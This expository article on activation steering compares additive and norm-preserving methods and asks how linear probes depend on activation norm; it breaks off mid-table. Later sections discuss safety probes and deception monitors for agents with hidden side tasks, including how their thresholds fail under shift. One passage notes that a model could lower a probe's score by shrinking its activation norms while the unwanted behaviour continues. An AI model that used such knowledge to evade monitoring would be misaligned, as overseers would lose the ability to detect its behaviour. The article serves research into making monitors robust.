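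To check how the probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall, they tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most of these probabilities peaked and then declined, and a few kept rising, as predicted. Many of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "laughter" for joy and "algebra" for mathematics. Steering at early layers more often favoured unrelated words. Because the tokens were chosen for their high probability at a large coefficient, this test can't show how most of the vocabulary behaves.

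The evidence is strongest for the effect on loss. In all the models tested, loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near a coefficient of zero, rose on both sides and levelled off at large values. Steering towards "evil" also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

The predicted S-curve held less reliably. For each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as partly verified, "more often true than false". It failed more often at early layers, in Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying. At some coefficients, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated before the concept dominated it.

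In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of that rise. The researchers wrote the prompt after seeing the problem, so the improved curve is weaker evidence than a correct prediction on the first try would have been.

### When the concept itself disappears

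The original judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a model that repeated "joyful" endlessly would count as a success. Stricter measures often show the concept declining at high coefficients, as Louapre found with the Eiffel Tower.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100, using separate instructions for each trait. Trait scores typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped across the whole range. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

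The decline can be abrupt. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the measured response reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 but had fallen back to about zero at 43. An S-curve fitted to these data sloped downwards, with its midpoint beyond the point of collapse. Anyone who fits such a curve should first check that the text is coherent at every coefficient included.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for the damage, that normal activations occupy a limited region and the later layers can't properly process activations pushed outside it. As the coefficient grew in Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log-odds of an answer with the concept over one without it rose linearly at first, then bent and flattened. The combined probability of the two answers, their measure of usable output, was highest near a coefficient of zero.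 Their formula fits most of these curves closely ($R^2$ above 0.95), but it has up to nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is weak evidence for the proposed cause. The flat ends of the curves also follow from the large-coefficient limit, without assuming a normal region. However, the limit alone doesn't explain why text deteriorates well before the coefficient gets that large, and a normal region may.

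### How far the theory reaches

The simplified model does not include the activation norm, so the same $\alpha v$ shifts the logits equally whether $h$ is long or short. In a real transformer, the final normalisation makes the shift from a small edit at the last layer proportional to the relative strength $\alpha / r$. The loss should then grow with the square of $\alpha / r$, so the same edit would increase the loss about four times as much for a token with half the norm. This is only a rough guide for edits at earlier layers.

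The assumption that each concept has its own set of words is also unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. Lies have no vocabulary of their own, which may explain why lying gave less regular curves than joy.

The paper concludes that steering always harms performance overall. This is nearly true by definition for the simplified model, because the theorem is about a perfectly trained model's loss on its training data. A real model makes errors, and a steering vector that corrects some of them can improve its results on a particular task. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), steering raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's scores on tests of common sense and school mathematics over a broad range of coefficients, and performance began to decline at 0.5, the largest value tried. This doesn't contradict the measured loss curves, which are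 averages over general web text.

### Choosing a coefficient in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use their results to propose a procedure for choosing the coefficient. A researcher first finds the largest coefficient at which the model has not clearly broken down. Signs of a breakdown are that a few tokens get nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt. Within that range, the researcher picks the coefficient that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the damage below a set limit, such as a maximum increase in loss. The researcher could check the upper bound with little compute by comparing the next-token probabilities after several unrelated prompts, since these converge as the coefficient becomes large.

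The procedure leaves the coefficient in raw units. The paper's plots extend to 200 for ordinary steering vectors and to 2,000 for vectors scaled to length 1. Aparin and Gaintseva needed a much wider search range for Gemma than for their other models to reach a given average concept score. Measuring the norm first would let a researcher search the same range of relative strengths in every model, such as 0 to 1, and treat anything near 3 as probably too much. The second step would still be necessary, because a researcher can't tell from the norm how much damage is acceptable.

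A relative strength also needs to be reported with the steered positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the largest coefficients used before the text became corrupted. For a Llama model, the maximum was 80 when steering only the last prompt token, 5 for the whole prompt, and 3 for every token of the prompt and the answer. For a Gemma model, the values were 50, 5 and 3.

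## Should steering leave the norm unchanged?

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards a concept and usually lengthens it. Since 2024, several research groups have treated the lengthening as a harmful side effect and built methods that turn the activation without changing its norm. However, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods and found that, at high strengths, a longer activation did less damage to the model's predictions.

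### The case for a fixed norm

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) observe that activations in the same layer have roughly equal norms. They argue that in additive steering, a short vector barely changes behaviour, while a long one pushes the norm out of its usual range.

Pham and Nguyen's example is Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 29.6 per cent of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. With a coefficient of 15, the method raised this to 33.7 per cent. A coefficient of 200 flipped four times as many answers between right and wrong, mostly for the worse, and accuracy fell to 23.7 per cent. Even a coefficient of 50 raised perplexity on ordinary text from 13.7 to 133.7. Pham and Nguyen's own method,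 which preserves the norm, reached 51.8 per cent accuracy and left perplexity at 13.7.

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) argues that angles are more practical than coefficients, because the right coefficient depends on the norm, which grows from layer to layer, whereas an angle means the same thing at every layer. The paper also notes that RMSNorm removes the norm before the activation enters each sub-layer. That is a good reason to measure edits as angles, but it weakens the case for preserving the norm, because a change in norm can't directly affect the sub-layer's computation.

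The argument for preserving the norm is stronger where Vu and Nguyen edit. They rotate the vector after the normalisation step, just before attention or the feed-forward network reads it, so no later step removes a change in length. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the normalised one would make it 41 per cent longer. Llama's feed-forward networks take two dot products with their input and multiply them together, so the output could roughly double. Most additive methods instead edit the residual stream, and the normalisation that follows prevents this.

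The assumption that norms are equal is only approximately true. Pham and Nguyen plot norms on a logarithmic scale, where a 20 per cent difference shifts a point by only 0.08, and the norms measured in Gemma 2 vary far too much for its activations to lie near one sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) still models each layer as a sphere, but like the other rotation methods, it restores each activation's own norm, so it can be applied even where norms differ between tokens.

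### How to rotate an activation

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) turns an activation along the shortest arc towards a concept direction. Aparin and Gaintseva use a version that gives every token the same final concept score, $g$. With $h = (1, 2, 2)$, $s = (0, 0, 1)$ and $g = 0.8$, the steps are:

1. Separate the norm, $r = 3$, from the direction, $u = (0.33, 0.67, 0.67)$, which has a concept score of 0.67.
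2. Remove the part of $u$ that lies along $s$ and scale the rest to length 1, which gives $v = (0.45, 0.89, 0)$.
3. Mix the two directions in the required proportions and restore the norm:

$$y = r\left(g\,s + \sqrt{1-g^2}\;v\right) = 3\,(0.8\,s + 0.6\,v) = (0.80,\ 1.61,\ 2.40).$$

The result has a norm of 3 and a concept score of 0.8. The original method also uses a rule, called a gate, to decide which activations to edit. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the gate compares each activation with $s$ and $-s$, and the method rotates the activation only if it is sufficiently more similar to $-s$, the opposite of the concept.

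Pham and Nguyen's method uses a linear probe to classify activations as desirable or undesirable. It leaves the desirable ones unchanged and reflects each undesirable one across the probe's decision boundary. A small network then predicts an angle, and the method rotates the original activation by that angle in the plane containing both it and its reflection.

Angular Steering rotates the part of each activation that lies in a fixed plane and leaves the rest unchanged. The plane is the same for all activations. One axis is the feature direction, such as refusal, and the other captures how that direction varies between layers. Suppose the part in the plane is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and the rest of the activation has length 12, so the norm is 13. Rotating to 90 degrees from the feature direction replaces $(3, 4)$ with $(0, 5)$, which also has length 5, so the norm is still 13.

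Vu and Nguyen rotated activations through a full circle in 10-degree steps, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Those with 7 billion or more parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide arc. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards the feature, largely fixed this. Both versions preserve the norm, so preserving it doesn't guarantee coherent text.

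### Do the gains come from the norm?

Pham and Nguyen's method differs from Inference-Time Intervention not only in preserving the norm but also in choosing which activations to edit and how far to turn each one. When they left out the predicted angle and only reflected activations, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 51.8 to 30.1 per cent, almost the unsteered level. A reflection also preserves the norm exactly, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right angle.

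The closest additive alternative in their tests used a network to predict a separate difference vector for each activation and reached only 33.7 per cent. But that network had to learn to predict 4,096 numbers per activation, rather than one angle, from fewer than 400 questions, so its poor result may reflect the harder learning problem.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, report what looks like the most direct evidence for preserving the norm. They argue that the formula Vu and Nguyen use in practice distorts the norm, and compare it with a standard rotation matrix at the same layers and angle setting. They count steering as successful when the HarmBench classifier judges that the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

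| Model | Success, Vu and Nguyen's formula | Success, rotation matrix | Refusals, Vu and Nguyen's formula | Refusals, rotation matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9% | 74.0% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 84.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.9% | 68.3% | 97.1% | 0% |

The norm can't explain this enormous difference, because both formulas preserve it. In their proof, Dang and Ngo set the angle to zero and show that Vu and Nguyen's formula still moves the activation. In the example above, it replaces $(3, 4)$ with $(5, 0)$. They then conclude that the norm has changed, but this doesn't follow, since both vectors have length 5.

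Vu and Nguyen's formula rotates every activation *to* the chosen angle, while the rotation matrix rotates it *by* that angle. A setting of 90 degrees turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 5)$ under Vu and Nguyen's formula and into $(-4, 3)$ under the rotation matrix. Dang and Ngo chose the setting that worked best for the rotation matrix, which puts Vu and Nguyen's formula at a disadvantage.

The outputs also suggest that Vu and Nguyen's formula did not damage the models, which refused almost every request in standard phrases. Dang and Ngo noticed that PolyGuard, another classifier, tends to flag garbled text as unsafe, yet it flagged at most 8 per cent of these answers. The formula probably just rotated the activations to an angle that produces refusals.

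Dang and Ngo report coherence only for the complete methods, not for this ablation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of repeated four-word sequences, averaged over all angles, was 46 per cent with standard Angular Steering and 5 per cent with Selective Steering. In Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 82 and 2 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were 10 and 11 per cent, which is no improvement.

Selective Steering also edits only the layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of the feature direction. With the same rotation matrix, rotating at all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a success rate of 31 per cent, compared with 74 per cent at the selected layers. PolyGuard flagged 98 per cent of the answers from the all-layer version, which suggests that the text was garbled even though the norm was perfectly preserved. The choice of layers may therefore explain much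 of the gain in coherence.

The paper's main results can't show whether rotation beats addition either. The figures for plain addition and standard Angular Steering match to four decimal places on all four measures of steering success in all eight models. Both sets probably come from the same runs.

### Comparisons that hold more constant

*GGSS* (2026), which steers vision-language models away from social bias, compares additive and spherical updates with the same gate. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the differences were within sampling noise. In Pixtral-12B, the spherical update reduced bias significantly more than the additive ones, which lowered a general test score by 6.3 percentage points.

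At the highest steering strength in Pixtral-12B, plain addition raised bias to about nine times its unsteered level. Restoring the norm afterward didn't help, because 72 of 80 answers were then unusable. Since this variant preserves the norm as exactly as a rotation does, something other than the norm must have caused the failure, such as the angle each token reaches.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that a spherical update protects better against harmful prompts than a matched additive one. If the two were matched by step length, they would turn the activation by different angles. For example, an additive step perpendicular to the activation and equal to it in length turns it by 45 degrees, while a spherical update along an arc of the same length turns it by about 57 degrees. A fair test of the norm's effect has to compare updates that end in the same direction.

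Many directions remain possible even when the norm and the concept score are both fixed. Rotating along the shortest arc is the best choice only if changes in all directions do equal harm. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead look for the direction that disturbs other features least, giving more weight to changes in directions where ordinary activations are typically large. Their method steered more successfully than rotation along the shortest arc, without lowering performance on unrelated tasks.

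They also report that Angular Steering succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, while Dang and Ngo obtain 67 per cent on the same model with the adaptive version. Rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on implementation and tuning.

### How much addition lengthens an activation

Suppose an edit adds a multiple of $s$ and raises the concept score from $c$ to $g$. The part of the activation perpendicular to $s$ doesn't change. Its length is $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$ before the edit and $r'\sqrt{1-g^2}$ after it, where $r'$ is the new norm. Setting the two equal gives

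$$\frac{r'}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-g^2}}.$$

For $h = (1, 2, 2)$, adding a vector of length 0.98 raises the score to 0.8 and gives $(1, 2, 2.98)$. The new norm is 3.73, or 1.24 times the old one. Rotating $h$ to the same score gives $(0.80, 1.61, 2.40)$, which has the same direction. Rotation therefore produces the same vector as addition followed by rescaling to the old norm, and it shrinks the original content.

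When the activation starts perpendicular to the concept, addition increases its norm by 5 per cent at a final score of 0.3, 15 per cent at 0.5 and 40 per cent at 0.7. Norms in Llama and Qwen models already vary by 10 to 15 per cent, so addition up to a score of about 0.5 leaves most of them close to their usual range. This weakens the argument that addition makes activations abnormally long. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a relative strength of 0.58, near the point where Louapre's Eiffel Tower model began to lose fluency.

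### Six methods at matched concept scores

Aparin and Gaintseva's six methods all move the activation within the plane that contains it and the concept direction. They differ in what they keep constant across tokens and in their effect on the norm.

| Method | Same for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Added vector | Changes |
| Renormalised addition | Vector added before rescaling | Preserved |
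| Matched addition | Final concept score | Changes |
| Spherical steering | Final concept score | Preserved |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Angle of turn | Preserved |
| Scaled spherical steering | Final concept score | Multiplied by a chosen factor |

The tests covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Each concept direction was the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative examples in 256 pairs. The researchers steered every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model. Plain addition, renormalised addition and fixed-angle rotation give different tokens different concept scores, while the other methods gave every token the same score. The researchers therefore chose the strengths of those three methods so that their average score matched that of the others.

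Matched addition and spherical steering give each token the same direction, so comparing them isolates the effect of the norm. They performed about equally at low scores, but at high scores matched addition was much better, with lower perplexity and higher accuracy on a general knowledge test.

Scaled spherical steering let the researchers vary the norm directly. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in the intended behaviour in percentage points, both averaged over models and datasets.

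| Concept score | Perplexity, norm preserved | Perplexity, norm 20% longer | Behaviour, norm preserved | Behaviour, norm 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20 per cent gave the lowest perplexity in every run, cutting it by a factor of about 1.8 compared with preserving the norm. But neither version is usable, because perplexity remains far too high. If the unsteered perplexity were 10, the steered model's would be about 1,500 with the norm preserved and 840 with the larger norm. The intended behaviour also improves less at 0.7 than at 0.3.

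A score of 0.3 already gives most of the benefit, and at that score the norm makes almost no difference. The result is good evidence that the norm affects how badly extreme steering damages a model, but little reason to prefer one norm over another at moderate strengths.

At high scores, perplexity was still falling at 1.2, the largest factor tested, so the best value is unknown. Matched addition also did well, and at a score of 0.7 it would lengthen a perpendicular activation by a factor of 1.40. Shortening the activation by 10 per cent raised perplexity to 262 times its normal value.

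Aparin and Gaintseva also tested moving the activation off the shortest arc while preserving its norm and concept score. Turning the rest of its content by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by roughly a further 22 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues succeeded with a method that deliberately leaves the arc. The two results can both hold, because a carefully chosen path off the arc can be better than the shortest arc even if most such paths are worse. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the least harmful direction, while Aparin and Gaintseva used random directions, directions of high variance and concept directions from other datasets.

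### Why would a longer activation help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm partly determines how much information a token can represent. If so, strong steering at a fixed norm would leave less capacity for information from the context, and increasing the norm would restore some of that capacity.

The trouble with this hypothesis is that later sub-layers read only the direction, so a longer activation can make a difference only when they add their outputs to it. If $F$ is a later sub-layer and $k$ the scaling factor, then

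$$k h + F(\text{Norm}(k h)) = k\left(h + \tfrac{1}{k}\,F(\text{Norm}(h))\right).$$

The same step applies at every later layer, and the final normalisation removes the overall factor $k$. In all the models tested, making the activation 20 per cent longer is therefore equivalent to shrinking everything that later layers add at that token by 17 per cent. If "capacity" means anything beyond the size of the existing activation relative to what later layers add, it cannot affect the output in this architecture.

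The simpler explanation is that later layers turn a longer activation less. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation norm roughly equals the layer number, so it grows from about 24 at the steered layer to 32 at the end. If the later layers together add a vector perpendicular to the activation, that vector has length $\sqrt{32^2 - 24^2} \approx 21$ and turns the activation by 41 degrees. The same vector would turn an activation 20 per cent longer by only 36 degrees.

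Turning less could help for either of two reasons. Later layers may produce harmful outputs when their input is heavily steered, and a longer activation dilutes those outputs. Or the outputs may be sound but too large relative to the original content, because rotation has shrunk that content. At a score of 0.7, rotation reduces the original content of a perpendicular activation to 71 per cent of its former length, and multiplying the activation by 1.40 would restore it.

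The results at a score of 0.5 slightly favour the explanation that later layers' outputs are harmful. If the shrunken content were the only problem, the best factor for lengthening a perpendicular activation would be about 1.15, but perplexity kept falling, from 7.98 at a factor of 1.0 to 6.88 at 1.1 and 6.21 at 1.2. At a score of 0.1, where later layers should still work normally, lengthening the activation slightly increased perplexity, as expected if it dilutes useful outputs. Both effects may be present, and the steps between factors are too coarse to separate them.

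### Why renormalising sometimes makes no difference

One result seems to contradict the others. Plain and renormalised addition also give each token's activation the same direction and differ only in its norm, yet they performed almost identically at every strength. If a longer activation protects the model at a score of 0.7, plain addition should have performed clearly better at that score.

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the distribution of concept scores across tokens matters more than preserving the norm. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity far more than renormalised addition did at high scores, although both methods preserve the norm.

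The first token may explain much of the difference. A fixed vector long enough to give ordinary tokens a score of 0.7 hardly turns the first token, because its norm is so large. Spherical steering and matched addition turn the first token by 44 degrees if its score starts at zero, and fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as it turns every other token. A turn that large could disrupt the first token's role as an attention sink and make many heads write unsuitable vectors at every later position.

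This explanation would account for both results. After plain or renormalised addition, the sink is almost intact and later layers write normally, so diluting their outputs helps little. When a method gives every token the same high score, the sink changes and later layers' outputs become harmful, so a larger norm helps by diluting them. Nobody has tested this. A simple test would be to leave the first token unsteered and see whether the larger norm loses its advantage.

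### Scaling a layer's outputs

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) steer by multiplying the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks by learned numbers, one for each layer and token position, instead of adding a new vector. They train these numbers to switch the model between a right and a wrong answer, leave other predictions alone and mostly keep the activations almost unchanged.

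The method can change the direction of the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs it scales. They describe it as changing magnitudes without otherwise changing directions, but this is true only of each output separately. For example, adding an output that is perpendicular to the stream and half as long turns the stream by 27 degrees, and doubling that output increases the turn to 45 degrees. A negative multiplier can turn the stream the other way.

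On two artificial tasks in GPT-2 small, this kind of scaling was about as good as learned steering vectors at switching answers without disturbing other predictions. It also needs far fewer parameters: 912, compared with about 1.46 million for steering vectors, when editing one place per layer for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. But steering vectors generalised better in a separate test in GPT-2 small. On new prompts for a task about capital cities, they scored −0.12 and scaling scored −1.57, where 0 means that every answer switches as intended.

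Some of the experiments scale the residual stream, which changes only its norm at the edited layer. In a GPT-2 XL example, the model must identify which of two people receives a book. The learned multipliers lengthened activations at the correct name, around layers 15 to 20, and shortened them at the other name. Reversing the multipliers made the model prefer the other name.

The norm can therefore affect an answer, probably because later writes change a token's existing content less when its activation is longer. But the multipliers were trained for this purpose, so the example doesn't show that the norm changes from ordinary steering have comparable effects.

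### What would settle the disagreement

A decisive experiment would compute one target direction for each token and vary only the norm, testing the original norm, the norm that addition produces and a range of scaling factors up to perhaps 2. Every version would use the same gate and steer the same tokens. Each would be run twice, with and without steering the first token. The comparison would be most informative at concept scores between 0.2 and 0.5, where steering has a clear effect and the model still works. Human or model judges should also rate freely written answers, because perplexity on encyclopedia text is a poor measure of whether a steered answer is useful.

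The experiment should cover several layers, since Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one depth. If the norm matters only through what later layers add, its effect should shrink as steering is applied closer to the output and vanish after the last layer. Preserving the norm would be justified if the original norm performed best at moderate strengths and most depths. If all norms performed equally well there, researchers could use whichever of addition and rotation is more convenient.

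A second run could separate the two explanations for the benefit of a larger norm by recording what the later layers add in an unsteered model, then adding those outputs to the steered activation in place of the layers' new outputs. If a larger norm still helped, the reason would be that it avoids shrinking the original content. If it no longer helped, it must have been diluting harmful outputs from the later layers.

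## Do probes depend on magnitude as well as direction?

A linear probe scores an activation with norm $r$ and direction $u$ as $r\,(w \cdot u) + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. It classifies the activation as positive when the score is above zero. If $w \cdot u = 0.3$ and $b = -4$, the score is −1 at a norm of 10 and 2 at a norm of 20, so the classification changes even though the direction is the same.

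| Norm | Score | Probability from a logistic probe | $w \cdot u$ needed for a positive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 27% | above 0.40 |
| 13.3 | 0 | 50% | above 0.30 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | above 0.20 |

The probe's classification depends on the norm because of the constant $b$. If $b$ were zero, the sign of the score would depend only on direction. A nonzero alarm threshold has the same effect as a constant, because comparing $r\,(w \cdot u)$ with 4 is the same as subtracting 4 and comparing with zero.

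If every norm in a set of texts grows by the same factor, the scores spread out but stay in the same order. The probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) therefore doesn't change, but a fixed threshold can start to misclassify cases. If norms change by different amounts, the order can change too. For example, with $b = -4$, an activation with $w \cdot u = 0.2$ and a norm of 20 scores 0, while one with $w \cdot u = 0.3$ and a norm of 10 scores only −1.

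### Probes with and without the norm

For each of seven models and four datasets, Aparin and Gaintseva trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on activations divided by their norm, and one on the norm alone. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Raw activation | Divided by its norm | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
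| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Normalising the activations changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm alone gave an accuracy of between 45 and 58 per cent, which is close to guessing.

For most of these models the agreement isn't surprising. At three-quarters depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the norm at the last prompt token varies by only 6 per cent on TruthfulQA and 7 per cent on CivilComments. If the probes read that token, dividing each activation by its norm is almost the same as dividing them all by one constant. Gemma-2-9B-it is a harder test, because its norms vary by 51 and 82 per cent on the same datasets. Its accuracy on CivilComments was still similar, at 65.9 per cent with raw activations and 65.0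 per cent with normalised ones. A raw probe could limit the effect of varying norms by learning a constant term near zero. Gemma's probes were the least accurate on all four datasets, but since normalising didn't help, the varying norms are probably not the reason.

This is good evidence that the norm carries little information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, though the norm may carry more about other properties. A linear probe on the norm alone can only separate long activations from short ones, so it would miss a property that makes some activations unusually long and others unusually short.

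The bigger limitation is that each probe's training and test examples came from the same dataset, so their norms had similar distributions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a raw probe when norms shift between training and use. Even if a property is encoded entirely in the direction, a change in norm can flip the probe's classification, as in the example with $w \cdot u = 0.3$.

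### Where norms can shift

Text position is one source of variation in magnitude, because the first token's activation often has an enormous norm. Many probes average their scores over all tokens, which gives activations with large norms more weight. If the first token's activation has a norm of 1,000 and $w \cdot u = 0.3$, it adds 3 to the average score of a 100-token prompt but only 0.03 to that of a 10,000-token prompt. A constant fitted on short prompts would be wrong for long ones.

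Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones. They attribute this to averaging across tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document, and they instead take the highest token score. They did not test whether activation norm contributes to the failure, and their remedy doesn't remove its influence. As they define it, the small network that processes each activation adds no constants, so doubling an activation doubles its score, and taking the maximum favours tokens whose activations have large norms.

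The most direct evidence of a norm shift comes from comparing languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) report in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that the mean norm at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B ranges from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese. On a probe with $w \cdot u = 0.03$ and $b = -4.5$, a typical Greek activation would score −0.8 and a typical Chinese activation with the same direction would score 1.0.

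Yoo and colleagues also tested a threshold set on English text for activation capping, a safety method that raises an activation's projection onto an "assistant" direction whenever it falls below the threshold. In the model's normal assistant role, the average projection was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Differences in direction probably explain more of this than differences in norm. When the researchers computed the assistant direction separately in each language, its cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish. Chinese also fell below the threshold despite having the largest norms, which should make the threshold easier to reach if it is positive. The evidence from Chinese is only suggestive, because the norms were measured at layer 32 and capping applies to layers 46 to 53.

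A change of format can also disrupt a probe. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on about 163,000 transcripts and used the probes to detect AI agents working on hidden side tasks. Keeping the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, rather than removing it, lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models, but changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest. The norm can't fully explain the drop, because one of these probes divides every activation by its norm and still got worse.

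After fine-tuning, a probe can still rank prompts fairly well while its old threshold does little better than guessing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six models, then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which removed its refusals, and applied the old probes unchanged. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.995. But in 49 of them, the old threshold classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50. The further the average score had moved, the less accurate the threshold tended to be (rank correlation −0.80).

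A uniform change of norm or the addition of the same vector to every activation would produce this pattern, and Lee and colleagues don't separate the two. The scores could help distinguish them. If all norms grow by a factor $k$, the mean and standard deviation of $r\,(w \cdot u)$ are both multiplied by $k$, whereas adding a constant vector shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Comparing the norms before and after fine-tuning would be simpler.

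The risk is greater when developers train a model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and refits the probe as the model changes. In principle, a model could lower a raw probe's score just by reducing the norm of its activations, since the next sub-layer uses only their direction. Dividing the activations by their norm would prevent this, though the model could still lower the score by changing their direction.

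### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Other detectors have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) argues that a detector can look well calibrated on curated prompts but have a very different false-alarm rate on real users' conversations. It uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on new kinds of harmless text.

The effect can be severe. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a harmfulness detector that uses a model's internal signals. On text like its training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.925 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a detector misses most positives or raises many false alarms). On some other kinds of text, AUROC was still 0.76 to 0.86, but F1 at the original threshold fell to between 0.006 and 0.020. On Japanese text, harmless prompts tended to score higher than harmful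 ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best probability threshold for classifiers of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. For a logistic probe, these thresholds correspond to logits of −4.6 and 1.0.

Even a small change in activation magnitude can matter when a probe's threshold is strict. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, so many of the deceptive runs must have scored only slightly above the looser threshold. If their activations became slightly smaller, the probe could miss most of these runs while its AUROC barely changed.

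None of these results shows that the norm caused the failure. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) offers a different explanation for failures in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes lost accuracy on new kinds of text, although new probes trained on that text worked well. The activations still contained the information, but its relationship to correctness had changed, which rescaling the activations would not fix.

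### Probes that combine layers

A probe can also take several layers as input, with their activations joined into one long vector. Because norms grow with depth, the late layers can dominate. Suppose an early layer has a norm of 10, a late layer has a norm of 50, and the two are equally informative. To add 1 to the score, the probe needs weights of length at least 0.1 on the early layer but only 0.02 on the late one. Training usually penalizes the squared length of the weights (an L2 penalty). This penalty is 25 times as large for the early layer (0.01 versus 0.0004), so the probe will rely mostly on the late one.

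Compressing the joined vector can make this worse. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) joins all layers and reduces them to 512 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If one layer's activations are five times as long as another's and otherwise similar, their variance is 25 times as large, so the reduction favours them. The paper also standardises the data, but if it does so only after the reduction, it can't recover any early-layer information already lost.

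*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found little benefit from joining activations from all layers. A linear probe on all layers performed about as well as one on a single layer at 80 per cent depth, and a small neural network performed better with the single layer. This could be because late layers dominated the joined activations, or because the layers contained much the same information.

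Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers between 30 and 90 per cent depth and avoid the problem in different ways. Their linear probes each read one layer, and the final score is the average across layers. A larger probe, called axial, subtracts each layer's mean activation and then divides by that layer's typical norm. This gives the layers similar scales, but a token with an unusually large norm still stands out. A third probe, called EFC, divides each token's activation at every layer by its own root mean square before joining the layers, which removes the norm entirely.

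### What each remedy discards

| Step before or after the probe | Does a token's norm still affect the score? | Information discarded |
|---|---|---|
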